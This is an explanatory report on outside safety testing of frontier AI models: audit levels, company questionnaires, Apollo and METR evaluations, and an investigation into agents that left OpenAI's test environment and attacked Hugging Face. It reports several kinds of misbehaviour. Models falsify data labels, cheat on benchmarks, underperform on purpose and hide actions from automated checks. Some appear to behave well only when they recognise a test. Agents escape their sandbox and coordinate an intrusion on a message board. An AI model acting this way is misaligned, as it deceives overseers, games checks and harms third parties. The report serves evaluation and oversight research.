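To meet short deadlines, the institute piloted three tiers of tests. Automated tests covered many areas and took one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. If they suggested a worrying rise in ability, staff spent another week or two on manual work, such as tailoring prompts and studying individual failures. Experts spent several weeks on further testing if there was a large jump in ability or the manual work produced a worrying result.

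This order saves time because the quick automated tests decide whether the slower ones are worth running, but a false negative at the start ends the inquiry. If the quick tests miss 30% of models with a dangerous ability, the later tiers can catch at most 70% of those models. The institute said that how well the quick tests predict the results of the slower ones is an open question. An assessor who copies this design could reserve a day for an in-depth test in one area where the quick tests found nothing.

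The Frontier Model Forum gives outside assessments three purposes, confirmation, robustness and supplementation, which all build on work the developer has already done. If the question is whether a model can break into a company's network, an assessor doing confirmation checks the developer's own test, perhaps by rerunning it. An assessor doing robustness tests the same claim with their own method. An assessor doing supplementation provides skills or staff that the developer lacks, for example by building the simulated network. The Forum acknowledges that supplementation has less to do with checking safety claims than the other two purposes do.

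The Forum says that assessors who cannot rerun everything usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a decision threshold. Suppose a developer will delay a release if a model scores 50 or more on any dangerous-capability test, and the model scored 48 on autonomous AI research and 12 on biology. If a rerun could move either score by up to five points, only rerunning the AI research test could change the decision.

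In June 2025, METR published *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, which describes the information it thinks outsiders need to see these risks. METR has also used written questions in its own assessments. Its *Progress Report* (2025) says that OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" during the GPT-5 evaluation, and that the answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. Some results are hard to interpret without such answers. For example, a harmless-looking chain of thought is weak evidence if the developer trained the model to produce harmless-looking reasoning, and an outsider may have no way to learn this except by asking.

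Other lists cover narrower subjects. METR (2025) reports that its staff contributed to STREAM, a standard for what companies should share to show that their evaluations are rigorous. STREAM so far focuses on chemical and biological weapons. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a 2026 paper, groups its questions about models used inside a company under capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the urgency of such questions with Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities. Anthropic had it available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, and an assessor who arrived a week before the announcement would have missed most of that period.

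### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) according to how much the assessor has to take on trust. The paper describes its cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | A question it can answer | What the assessor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Does this system show a dangerous ability in standard tests? | Most of what the company says |
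| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Did the company follow its own release rules for this model? | That the records sampled are typical, and that the company is not actively deceiving the assessor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Has the company carried out a major training run without disclosing it? | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent |
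| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Is the company hiding even a small training run, or a version without safeguards? | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks |

An assessment lasting a few days does not meet even AAL-1, which also includes access to several versions of the model, its chain of thought and its output probabilities. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers within about a year of the state of the art, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to be practical by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if enough investment began soon.

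The levels matter most when the answer is reassuring. If an assessor with three weeks of access reports that a company has no undisclosed models, that conclusion depends almost entirely on the company's word. An assessor with little time should therefore prefer questions they can answer from their own observations.

AAL-2 adds a check that the model under audit is the one the company has deployed. It also lets the assessor reproduce some of the developer's tests and interview staff about how they make decisions in practice. The interviews could reveal whether managers considered a worrying result before a release. At AAL-1, an assessor would learn this mainly from documents and the company's statements.

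### One model or the whole company

Brundage and colleagues argue that a correct finding about one model can still give a false impression of its developer. They describe four ways this can happen:

- The assessor examines the main public product, while staff use a riskier model with wider permissions.
- The company later gives the same model a new tool or relaxes a filter, and the findings no longer apply.
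- Parts that are safe separately are unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm as part of an agent that uses many tools in sequence.
- The company protects its public interface well but its model weights poorly. A thief could then run the model without any of the safeguards the assessor tested.

They therefore want audits to cover a company's models and systems, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Hardware records can reveal an undisclosed large training run. Knowing who wrote a document, and under what pressures, helps an assessor judge how far to trust it.

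The argument is convincing as a warning against generalising from one model to a company, but less so as a reason for every assessor to examine the company. A hospital choosing an AI assistant mainly needs to know how that product behaves with the hospital's settings and records, which it would not learn from a review of the developer's management. An assessor who divided a week between models, hardware and management would learn little about any of them. Several of the paper's authors work for assessment organisations, including METR and Apollo, that could benefit from demand for broader audits.

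An assessor with a week can get some of the benefit by first asking the developer which models its staff use, what each can do without human approval, and which versions the company has tested. If the answer shows that an internal coding agent has wider permissions than the public product, the assessor can ask to test that agent instead. If the developer refuses, the assessor can report that the findings do not cover the agent.

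### What companies write in a questionnaire

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers partly on their answers to a questionnaire. The institute is a non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Of the questionnaire's 35 questions, 16 concern whistleblowing, seven concern outside testing before release, three concern models used inside the company, and nine concern other safety practices. Most of the questions are multiple choice, with room for comments.

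The institute ran the survey twice in 2025. The July edition included answers on outside testing from OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Fortune (2025) reported that five of eight companies responded to the December edition. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) responded to the newest edition, from July 2026, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI also received the only failing overall grades. Not responding may have contributed, since taking part in the survey is one of the 37 indicators behind the grades.

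Zhipu's answers show the need for follow-up questions. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 survey, it answered "yes" when asked whether it had commissioned independent tests of its model before release. In its comment, it wrote only that it intended to share the model with certain organisations, which it preferred not to name. Yet it also reported that an outside evaluator had been given more than three weeks of continuous access. In 2026 it answered "no" to the same question about its current model. An assessor could have resolved the contradiction in the 2025 answers by asking when the tests began and ended.

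A blank answer can mean different things. Google DeepMind and Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing section in 2026 because they reported no changes since the year before. The other three companies filled it in, but only one stated its deadlines for handling a report, and only two said whether their employment agreements could deter staff from disclosing safety concerns.

Four companies reported outside testing in 2026, but only two stated the longest period of continuous access. Both chose "more than two weeks" rather than "more than three weeks", so neither met the EU Code's figure of 20 business days.

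The Future of Life Institute cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It asks companies to leave out confidential information because it publishes their answers. An assessor with negotiated access can use the published answers as a list of claims to check against the company's records.

### A specific question and a vague one

The 2026 survey asked companies whether the released version of their latest flagship model was the same one that went through the final round of safety evaluations. They could answer that it was, that they had modified it and described all the changes, or that they had modified it without describing the changes.

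Google DeepMind ticked the box for having described all the changes. It commented that it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing, and that the model card summary had not mentioned them. It added that its full safety reports give more detail, and that it regarded the earlier Gemini 3.0 Pro as its last new flagship for this purpose. An assessor can ask what changed, when, and whether the company repeated any tests afterwards.

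Three of the other printed answers were a plain "yes". The survey prints Google DeepMind's answer twice, so one company's own answer appears to be missing. An assessor can also check a "yes" if the company keeps a digest of the weights it tested, by comparing that digest with one of the weights it released.

The survey also asked whether companies had a plan to keep "the AGI you're trying to build" controllable, safe and beneficial. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. All four printed answers were some form of "yes". OpenAI cited its mission, its safety research and its foundation's $25 billion commitment to health and AI resilience. Anthropic ticked the box for an internal plan and supplied a link to its compliance framework. Another company said it had not published its plan because the field was changing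 quickly and much remained uncertain.

An assessor would struggle to show that any of these answers is false, because the question does not define what counts as a plan. Another question in the survey is easier to check. It asks whether the company can return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, and whether it has tested this in the past year. OpenAI replied that it can do so rapidly and did so in 2025, after an update made GPT-4o too flattering. It did not say how long the rollback took, but an assessor could ask for the records and find out.

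A company can answer even a specific question with a policy statement. The survey asked whether a written policy requires the company to notify outside authorities if a model exceeds its limit for unacceptable risk, even if the company will not release the model. Google DeepMind quoted its safety framework, which says the company aims to share relevant information with governments where this would help safety. The assessor could instead ask whether any model has reached the limit and, if so, on what date the company told an authority.

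Questions also need to name the exact model. The survey asked about each company's most capable public model, but its list of those models was out of date. It named GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while OpenAI answered about GPT-5.5 and Google DeepMind about Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the companies had followed the list, their answers would have described older models.

One of the most useful questions was whether outside tests had finished before or after the model went into broad use inside the company. One company answered "before" and another "after". The answer can be checked from two dates, and it affects what the company should do next. If testing comes after broad internal use, delaying the public release does not protect the company's own systems in the meantime.

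### Where the lists agree and differ

All four bodies in the table include misuse and some form of loss of control, but they treat present harms very differently.

| Body | Misuse | Loss of control | Present harms | Basis for priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Chemical, biological and cyber | Agents that escape human oversight | Manipulation and unsafe advice | Greatest potential harm, and what a government can add |
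| Frontier Model Forum | Weapons and cyber | Autonomous AI research | Outside its focus on severe risks | Closeness to capability thresholds |
| Brundage and colleagues | One of four categories | Part of "unintended system behavior" | Emotional dependence and self-harm | Harm directly linked to a company's actions; no order among categories |
| Future of Life Institute | Tests of dangerous capabilities | A separate domain, existential safety | Nine of 37 indicators | Equal weight for each of six domains |

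Brundage and colleagues checked their categories against the 300 most recent entries in a public incident database. The categories covered every case that involved a general-purpose frontier system and caused very significant harm. This result supports the categories only for the kinds of harm that such databases record. The framework deliberately leaves out broad social changes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

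Comparing laws could help an assessor find neglected questions. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code all cover information security fully. The EU Code covers social harms such as emotional dependence only in part, and the two state laws do not cover them, so an assessor may need to ask developers about these harms directly.

Surveys of experts could show which questions deserve priority. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (September 2026) reported on a survey of national security professionals, including former senior officials and retired military officers. A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. This finding concerns tolerance for risk and does not show whether an assessor should begin with cyberattacks, concealed failures or company records.

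The seven experts who grade companies for the Future of Life Institute decide how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. But the institute keeps their individual grades confidential and publishes only averages, so outsiders cannot work out which indicators the experts considered most important.

None of these lists includes a calculation of an answer's value to a decision. The Forum's advice to rerun tests with results near a threshold comes closest, and the UK institute's tiers apply a similar idea to the order of tests. An assessor can use the lists to gather candidate questions, but still has to rank them by what the developer would do after each possible answer. For example, if the developer answers that the released model differs from the tested one, it could agree to repeat the most important tests on the released version. Few developers could name an answer about their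 plan for AGI that would lead them to take a comparable step.

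## Short tests before a model's release

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Apollo Research had three days to test it for deception and sabotage. Apollo found far less misbehaviour than in the previous model, but did not treat this as good evidence that Astra was safer.

### Three days with GPT-6 Astra

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra in six environments over three days and could read the model's chain of thought on two of those days. In one environment, a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%). Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100 (36%).

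The difference is too large to be chance, with 95% intervals of about 0.10% to 0.27% for Astra and 27% to 46% for Sol. Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 control runs in which Apollo's prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm welfare. At the earlier rate, it would have produced about 34. The earlier false labels were therefore probably not random slips, although the explanation may also have made the model more careful. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a human or failed to correct them.

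Astra's chain of thought also expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at the "xhigh" reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Astra's rate was 50.6% at the maximum setting. Apollo could not read Sol's chain of thought for this comparison, so it could not tell whether awareness had risen between the two models whose falsification rates differed so much.

Given this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider the low rates substantial evidence that Astra was either aligned (inclined to do what its developer and users intend) or misaligned.

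### Why the low rate was weak evidence

Astra's expressed awareness of being tested cannot explain the whole drop. If it expressed awareness in half of the labelling runs, and all 17 falsifications came from the other half, the rate in that half would be 0.34%, still about a hundredth of Sol's. If Astra were as prone to falsify as Sol and behaved well only when it recognised a test, it must also have recognised the test in about 99% of the remaining runs without saying so. Nobody can rule that out from the transcripts, because a model may not write down everything that affects its answer.

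What matters for the likelihood ratio is how often a dangerous model would produce equally good results. It could do so because it recognises the tests, or because the tests don't cover the situations in which it misbehaves. This gives

chance that a dangerous model passes = r + (1 − r)m

where r is the chance that it recognises the tests and behaves well for that reason, and m is the chance that the tests miss the danger even if it does not recognise them. If a safe model always passes, this is also the likelihood ratio of a pass. The table shows how far a pass lowers the chance of danger from a starting point of 10%.

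| Chance that a dangerous model recognises the tests (r) | Chance of danger after a pass, if m is 10% | Chance of danger after a pass, if m is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 7.7% |
| 90% | 9.2% | 9.5% |

Of Apollo's two reasons for caution, evaluation awareness raises r, and having only three days and six environments raises m. Repeating the same task another 10,000 times would not lower r or m. An assessor who would release the model only if the chance of danger were below 5% could do so in just one of the table's six cases.

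The assessor has to judge r for a hypothetical dangerous model, so they cannot simply set it to 41% or 51%. But those figures show that a model could recognise the tests, which is a reason to set r well above zero.

### Refusing to assess Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo faced a similar problem seven months earlier and gave no verdict. The blogger miclchen used an AI model to help collect published testing dates for *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, and spot-checked them. Apollo received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo has indicated that it had less testing time than those dates suggest. The UK institute had three working days for testing.

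*The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* (gentic.news, 2026) reports that Apollo's preliminary tests found no "egregious misalignment". Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because it expected further experiments to take a long time to develop. The article presents the case as an example of evaluation awareness interfering with testing.

A weak result can do harm if readers take it for a strong one. Suppose Apollo had reported only that it found nothing egregious, and suppose this result had a likelihood ratio of 0.9. If the developer's managers treated the ratio as 0.1, they would think the chance that the model was dangerous had dropped from 10% to 1.1%, when it had dropped only to 9.1%. If releasing a dangerous model meant a loss of 100 units and a delay meant a loss of 5, they would release the model, with an expected loss of 9.1. Without the report, they would have delayed and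 lost 5.

But a refusal also keeps results from people who could have interpreted them properly. With Astra, Apollo let OpenAI publish the counts with a statement that little could be concluded from them. This seems better than a refusal when the assessor has completed the planned tests, because others can check the reasoning and compare the next model with this one. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the system card to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

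Apollo did much the same with Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon in October. Apollo's *A Science of Scheming* reports that Argon misbehaved significantly less than earlier models, but also expressed awareness of being evaluated significantly more often, which made Apollo less confident in the improvement. When asked whether it was in an evaluation, Argon wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". It also scored close to the maximum on Apollo's tests of the ability to sabotage AI research. Those tests could not show how much more Argon could do, so Apollo was also less certain about the limits of its abilities.

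### METR's narrower questions

METR mostly avoided questions about alignment in its 2026 tests. It considers capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models, though it expects alignment to matter more as models improve.

METR (2026) had access to two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up OpenAI's agent software, and the company's answers to a questionnaire. METR still could not reliably measure the model's time horizon, because Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent setup.

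| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range of METR's tasks |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, because benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. Most of the evidence for that conclusion therefore came from outside METR's own test.

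METR found Sol's visible faults somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had detected the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour and told METR about it, which suggested that the company would also notice worse tendencies. METR said it might worry more if later models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Ten weeks later, Astra had a low rate of false labels, which could mean either that it had learned to avoid detection or that it had really improved. METR thinks a traditional test before release cannot distinguish the two, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

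METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 and tested it on five tasks. METR asked whether AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's AI research while the model was in development, and whether using the model would do so now. It did not try to assess the model's alignment or verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

A developer's summary can make such a test sound more conclusive than it was. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model remained well below its human engineers at automated AI research, and that METR's testing was "consistent with this conclusion". METR (2026) had run the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on its abilities, but the model did too well for the tasks to provide one. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting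 several weeks. But results that set no upper bound are also consistent with a considerably stronger model, so readers can infer little about the strength of the evidence from the word "consistent".

As METR's tasks became too easy to show the limits of what models could do, METR relied more on information from the company. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) based its assessment mainly on background trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and a staff interview, and used its own tests as a complement. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) referred readers to a later assessment that drew on much more internal information.

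| Test | Access | Question | What the assessor did not conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, Claude Opus 4.6 | Two checkpoints, the first 12 days before release | Does it pose alignment risks? | Anything formal |
| Apollo, GPT-6 Astra | Three days, two with chain of thought | Does it deceive or sabotage? | That low rates showed alignment |
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | Two versions, chain of thought, questionnaire | Can it automate AI research? | A reliable time horizon |
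| METR, Claude Opus 5.5 | Ten business days, five tasks | Does it dramatically speed up AI research? | Whether it was aligned or within company thresholds |

### Reading the reasoning and comparing checkpoints

For GPT-5, OpenAI gave several assessors direct access to the chain of thought, because scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own goals) may be visible only there. This works only if the model continues to write its reasoning openly. OpenAI found that Astra controls what it writes in its chain of thought better than Sol does, and is less likely to include incriminating information.

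Rates of expressed awareness are also hard to compare between tests. Forkast, a trade publication, reported that Apollo had earlier found awareness in 16% of Sol's samples and 43% of a GPT-5.5 checkpoint's. In the Astra tests, GPT-5.5's rate was 27.7%. The rate evidently depends on the tests, the settings or the checkpoint, so an assessor should compare models only within a single set of tests. Even then, a fall from 43% to 16% could mean that the newer model recognised fewer tests or mentioned them less often.

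Comparing checkpoints can help an assessor see how a good result came about. If misbehaviour falls during training while the model's awareness of being tested stays level, the improvement is more likely to be real than if awareness rises too. OpenAI studies this using a broader category, metagaming, which covers any reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario's story. It tracks metagaming throughout training because a model may later stop writing such reasoning legibly. An outside assessor could also use early checkpoints to save time, by trying new scenarios on one and replacing any that the model recognises as tests.

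A tester with white-box access can try to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes audits in which the company inhibited the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness. An assessor with three days and only an ordinary interface cannot do this.

### Scenarios that resemble real work

Another way to lower r is to make the tests harder to recognise. For Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 real tasks from its staff's coding sessions, replayed each conversation up to the final turn, and let the new model continue with simulated tools. A judge model compared each continuation with the original and mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with about 50% if the two had been indistinguishable.

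Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these tasks, far less than in Apollo's environments, although the two measurements are not strictly comparable. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The models could still have recognised some tests without showing it in their reasoning, which could have affected the result, but this comparison is better evidence of improvement than a low rate of misbehaviour in an obviously artificial setting.

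An outsider with a small query budget would struggle to copy this design. At Astra's rate of 0.063%, 300 realistic tasks have only a 17% chance of producing any serious flags. A scenario that strongly tempts the model to misbehave needs fewer runs, but the model may also recognize it as a test. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* found a related problem. Strong statements in GPT-5's instructions, such as "Your only goal is X", greatly affected how deceptively it behaved, but few ordinary users write such instructions. For Gemini 4 Argon, Apollo Research tested deception without explicit goals.

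The UK institute based a test of Astra on real incidents in which models had attacked open-source software projects. The test gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and simulated every tool so that no real system was at risk. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Changing one part of the instructions shows a developer what to fix, even if the absolute rates are doubtful.

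Evaluation awareness also makes bad results harder to interpret. Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the 60 cases are weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world. But the institute points out that models from other developers had wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before going beyond their instructions. A model that attacks only when it believes it is in a test could therefore still attack outside one.

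### Changing what a model thinks its grader wants

A model that behaves well in tests may be aligned, or it may be doing whatever it believes the grader rewards. In July 2026, Apollo Research published a method meant to distinguish between these explanations by measuring reward-seeking through "contrastive belief updates".

Suppose an assessor runs a contrastive test by giving a model two versions of a task it cannot complete. Background documents suggest that the grader rewards candid reports of failure in the first version and anything that looks like success in the second. If the model reports its failure 98% of the time in the first version and 95% in the second, its honesty hardly depends on what the grader wants. A model whose rate drops from 98% to 40% is honest mainly when it expects a reward for honesty. An ordinary test might have missed this difference and given both models 98%.

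This design can work even if the model knows it is being tested, because the assessor deliberately varies what the model believes about the test. But the model may not believe the documents. It may also treat the grader's preferences as a sign of what its developer really wants, in which case the gap partly measures obedience.

Apollo found that production reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, increases reward-seeking. If so, a drop in visible misbehaviour after such training is weaker evidence of alignment than it appears. In that case, an assessor with only a few days could reasonably spend one of them on a contrastive test.

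### How well cheap tests predict expensive ones

An assessor without time for a full test of scheming may look for a quick proxy. In 2024, Apollo Research tested GPT-4o and o1-preview on 14 tasks that covered scheming abilities, self-awareness and theory of mind (the ability to reason about what others believe). Later that year, it put o1 in fuller scenarios where the model's goal conflicted with its developer's, to see whether it would switch off oversight or manipulate data. In July 2025, Apollo reported that its "precursor" tests had limited power to predict results on the fuller ones.

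A weak proxy, like test A in the release example, can be worthless even if it takes almost no resources to run. If it flags 60% of dangerous models and 40% of safe ones, a clean result only lowers a 10% chance of danger to 6.9%, which is still above the 5% threshold for release.

A proxy that tests for an ability scheming requires can be more informative when a model lacks that ability. A model that really cannot reason about what its overseers know will struggle to deceive them systematically. But once every new model has the ability, the proxy gives the same result for all of them and doesn't show whether they will use it.

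Assessors can check a proxy before their access begins by running both it and the full test on models that are already public. They can't be very confident in the result, though. With eight models, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval of about −0.3 to 0.9. The correlation may also appear only because newer models score higher on everything, so it helps to check whether the proxy still predicts the full result among models of similar ability. If assessors can't validate the proxy, a few runs of the full scenario are probably a better use of the time than hundreds of runs of the proxy.

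### When a few days are enough

Short tests are good at catching gross failures. If a model falsifies labels in 36% of runs, ten runs have a 99% chance of including at least one falsification. In May 2025, Apollo found that an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. With less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, Apollo found evidence of deliberate underperformance. It could reach both findings without proving that any behavior was absent.

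Short tests can also show whether a new model differs much from an old one. After two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, METR judged it a low-risk incremental improvement on GPT-5. METR relied on its earlier, longer study of GPT-5 and on finding no changes to the model's design or training incentives that were critical to the risk. But small differences can add up over several releases. If each of five successive models is 20% more likely to deceive than the last, and assessors using short tests judge each one comparable to its predecessor, the fifth will be about 2.5 times as likely to deceive as the model they studied in depth.

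An assessor with three days of access should not claim that a model is aligned if it often mentions the test in its reasoning, or that its abilities stop at a certain level if it has nearly completed every task. The assessor can still report what the model did, how often, and in which situations. If building a new test would take most of the three days, the assessor could decline the question before access starts and spend the time on one they can answer with existing tests.

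An inconclusive result also has to pass the developer's review. METR says that OpenAI's review changed none of METR's conclusions about Sol. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary for Opus 5.5 before METR approved the final text. An assessor can ask the developer to agree in advance to include, in any system card that mentions the test, one unedited sentence from the assessor on what the results do not establish.

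## The Hugging Face investigation and its seven agreed questions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three outsiders learned about the agents while working on OpenAI's premises. Two were METR staff and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They published the terms of their access, so other assessors can see how the limits on questions, dates, data and models affected the answers.

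### The terms

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on 29 July to a scope of seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. All other questions were out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security compromise extended, and whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate.

The investigators expected to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in all. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs, including the raw chain of thought, and a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an improvised message board. The investigators also spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data, and OpenAI provided it several times.

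METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators' private report had more than 100, so the published version paraphrases many of these. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model.

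The investigators had secured the right to describe their scope and terms. Their report opens with a statement that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. But such a statement does not cover what investigators soften themselves. METR acknowledges that the investigators worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stands by the conclusions.

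### The questions and the answers

METR calls its answers preliminary.

| Agreed question | Answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Which models took part, and were any of them only for testing or never meant for release? | About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model not meant for release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public |
| 2. What instructions did the agents have? | Nearly all had a task from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, and a rule to use only one specified method |
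| 3. What did they do, in what order? | A day-by-day account, with some technical details taken from OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change? | Most wanted to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked, and they often recognised that the attack was outside their task |
| 5. Did they take active steps to conceal their actions? | Often from automated checks, rarely from people |
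| 6. Did they work together? | Yes. About 1,200 used the message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack |
| 7. Did the benchmark contribute to the behaviour? | Yes. Impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat |

The answer to question 4 changed the public account of the incident. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) had written that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the benchmark. The investigators found that the agents could already produce the benchmark's answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the scorer, because they wrongly believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating.

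An AI classifier examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions. The main motive was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, so the exact split is uncertain. But the finding affects the choice of remedy, because hiding the benchmark's answers better would do little to stop agents that already have them.

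OpenAI asked for question 7. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken in the intended way, and the transcripts show that agents began cheating when they concluded their task was impossible. But the investigators' main set of transcripts came only from agents working on this benchmark, so the investigators could not compare these agents with agents doing other work.

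According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI's own report found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the hardest 22%. If that figure is right, a hard task was about 47 times as likely to come up as an easier one. This is good evidence that difficulty mattered, but it doesn't show whether a model with different training would have reacted the same way.

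An assessor who accepts a question about the test should therefore also ask for a matching one about the model's training. Training was out of scope in this case, so the investigators could not follow up when one researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why the agents followed each other's requests.

### What METR had proposed the day before

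On 28 July, METR published a proposal for investigating serious incidents of this kind. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes two groups of questions, one about the character of the misbehaviour and one about its root cause. The proposal also covered how far the agents would have gone in other conditions. The table matches the proposal's main questions with the evidence needed to answer them.

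| Proposed question | Evidence needed | In the agreed scope? |
|---|---|---|
| Which models were involved, and how did their reasoning develop? | Transcripts with chain of thought | Yes |
| Did the agents conceal their actions or work together? | Transcripts and the agents' messages | Yes |
| Which safeguards were active? | Staff interviews and monitoring records | Their effectiveness was excluded |
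| Was the incident part of a broader pattern? | Transcripts from other dates and tasks | No |
| Would the agents have done worse things in other conditions? | Ability to run the model | No |
| Did particular training runs reinforce the behaviour? | Training data | No |
| Would the planned fixes remove the cause? | Training data, staff interviews and ability to run the corrected model | No |

Transcripts show what the agents did in the circumstances that arose. An assessor has to change the circumstances and run the model again to find out what they would do in others. For example, one agent decided on ethical grounds not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but continued with other parts of the attack. An assessor with access to the model could recreate that moment 100 times, varying how much the agent stood to gain, to see how readily it would decide differently.

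Nobody could run experiments on the main model, which was behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access", and told the investigators that its own researchers could not use it either. This was an understandable precaution after a break-in. If a developer has to shut a model down, an assessor can ask the developer to preserve the weights, tools and test environment so that someone can run the model later under stricter isolation.

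Investigators need training data to answer the root-cause questions. METR proposed using AI classifiers to search this data and count how often similar incidents had occurred during training. OpenAI has said that, from May, agents were using unsanctioned message boards in training. An assessor with the training records could check whether runs that used a board received higher rewards. If they did, training may have taught the models to look for one. A stronger test, which METR suggested for the most thorough investigations, would be to retrain a model without those runs and see whether the behaviour disappears.

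The question about safeguards needed much less access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. An outsider could investigate this by reading the alert logs and interviewing the people who received the alerts. The investigators were already interviewing staff, but mainly about the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had assembled the data.

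OpenAI concludes in its technical report that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. METR thought the cyberattack filters on public models would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it was not allowed to assess this and did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Readers therefore have to take OpenAI's word for a claim that bears directly on whether its public products are safe.

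### A window chosen by the developer

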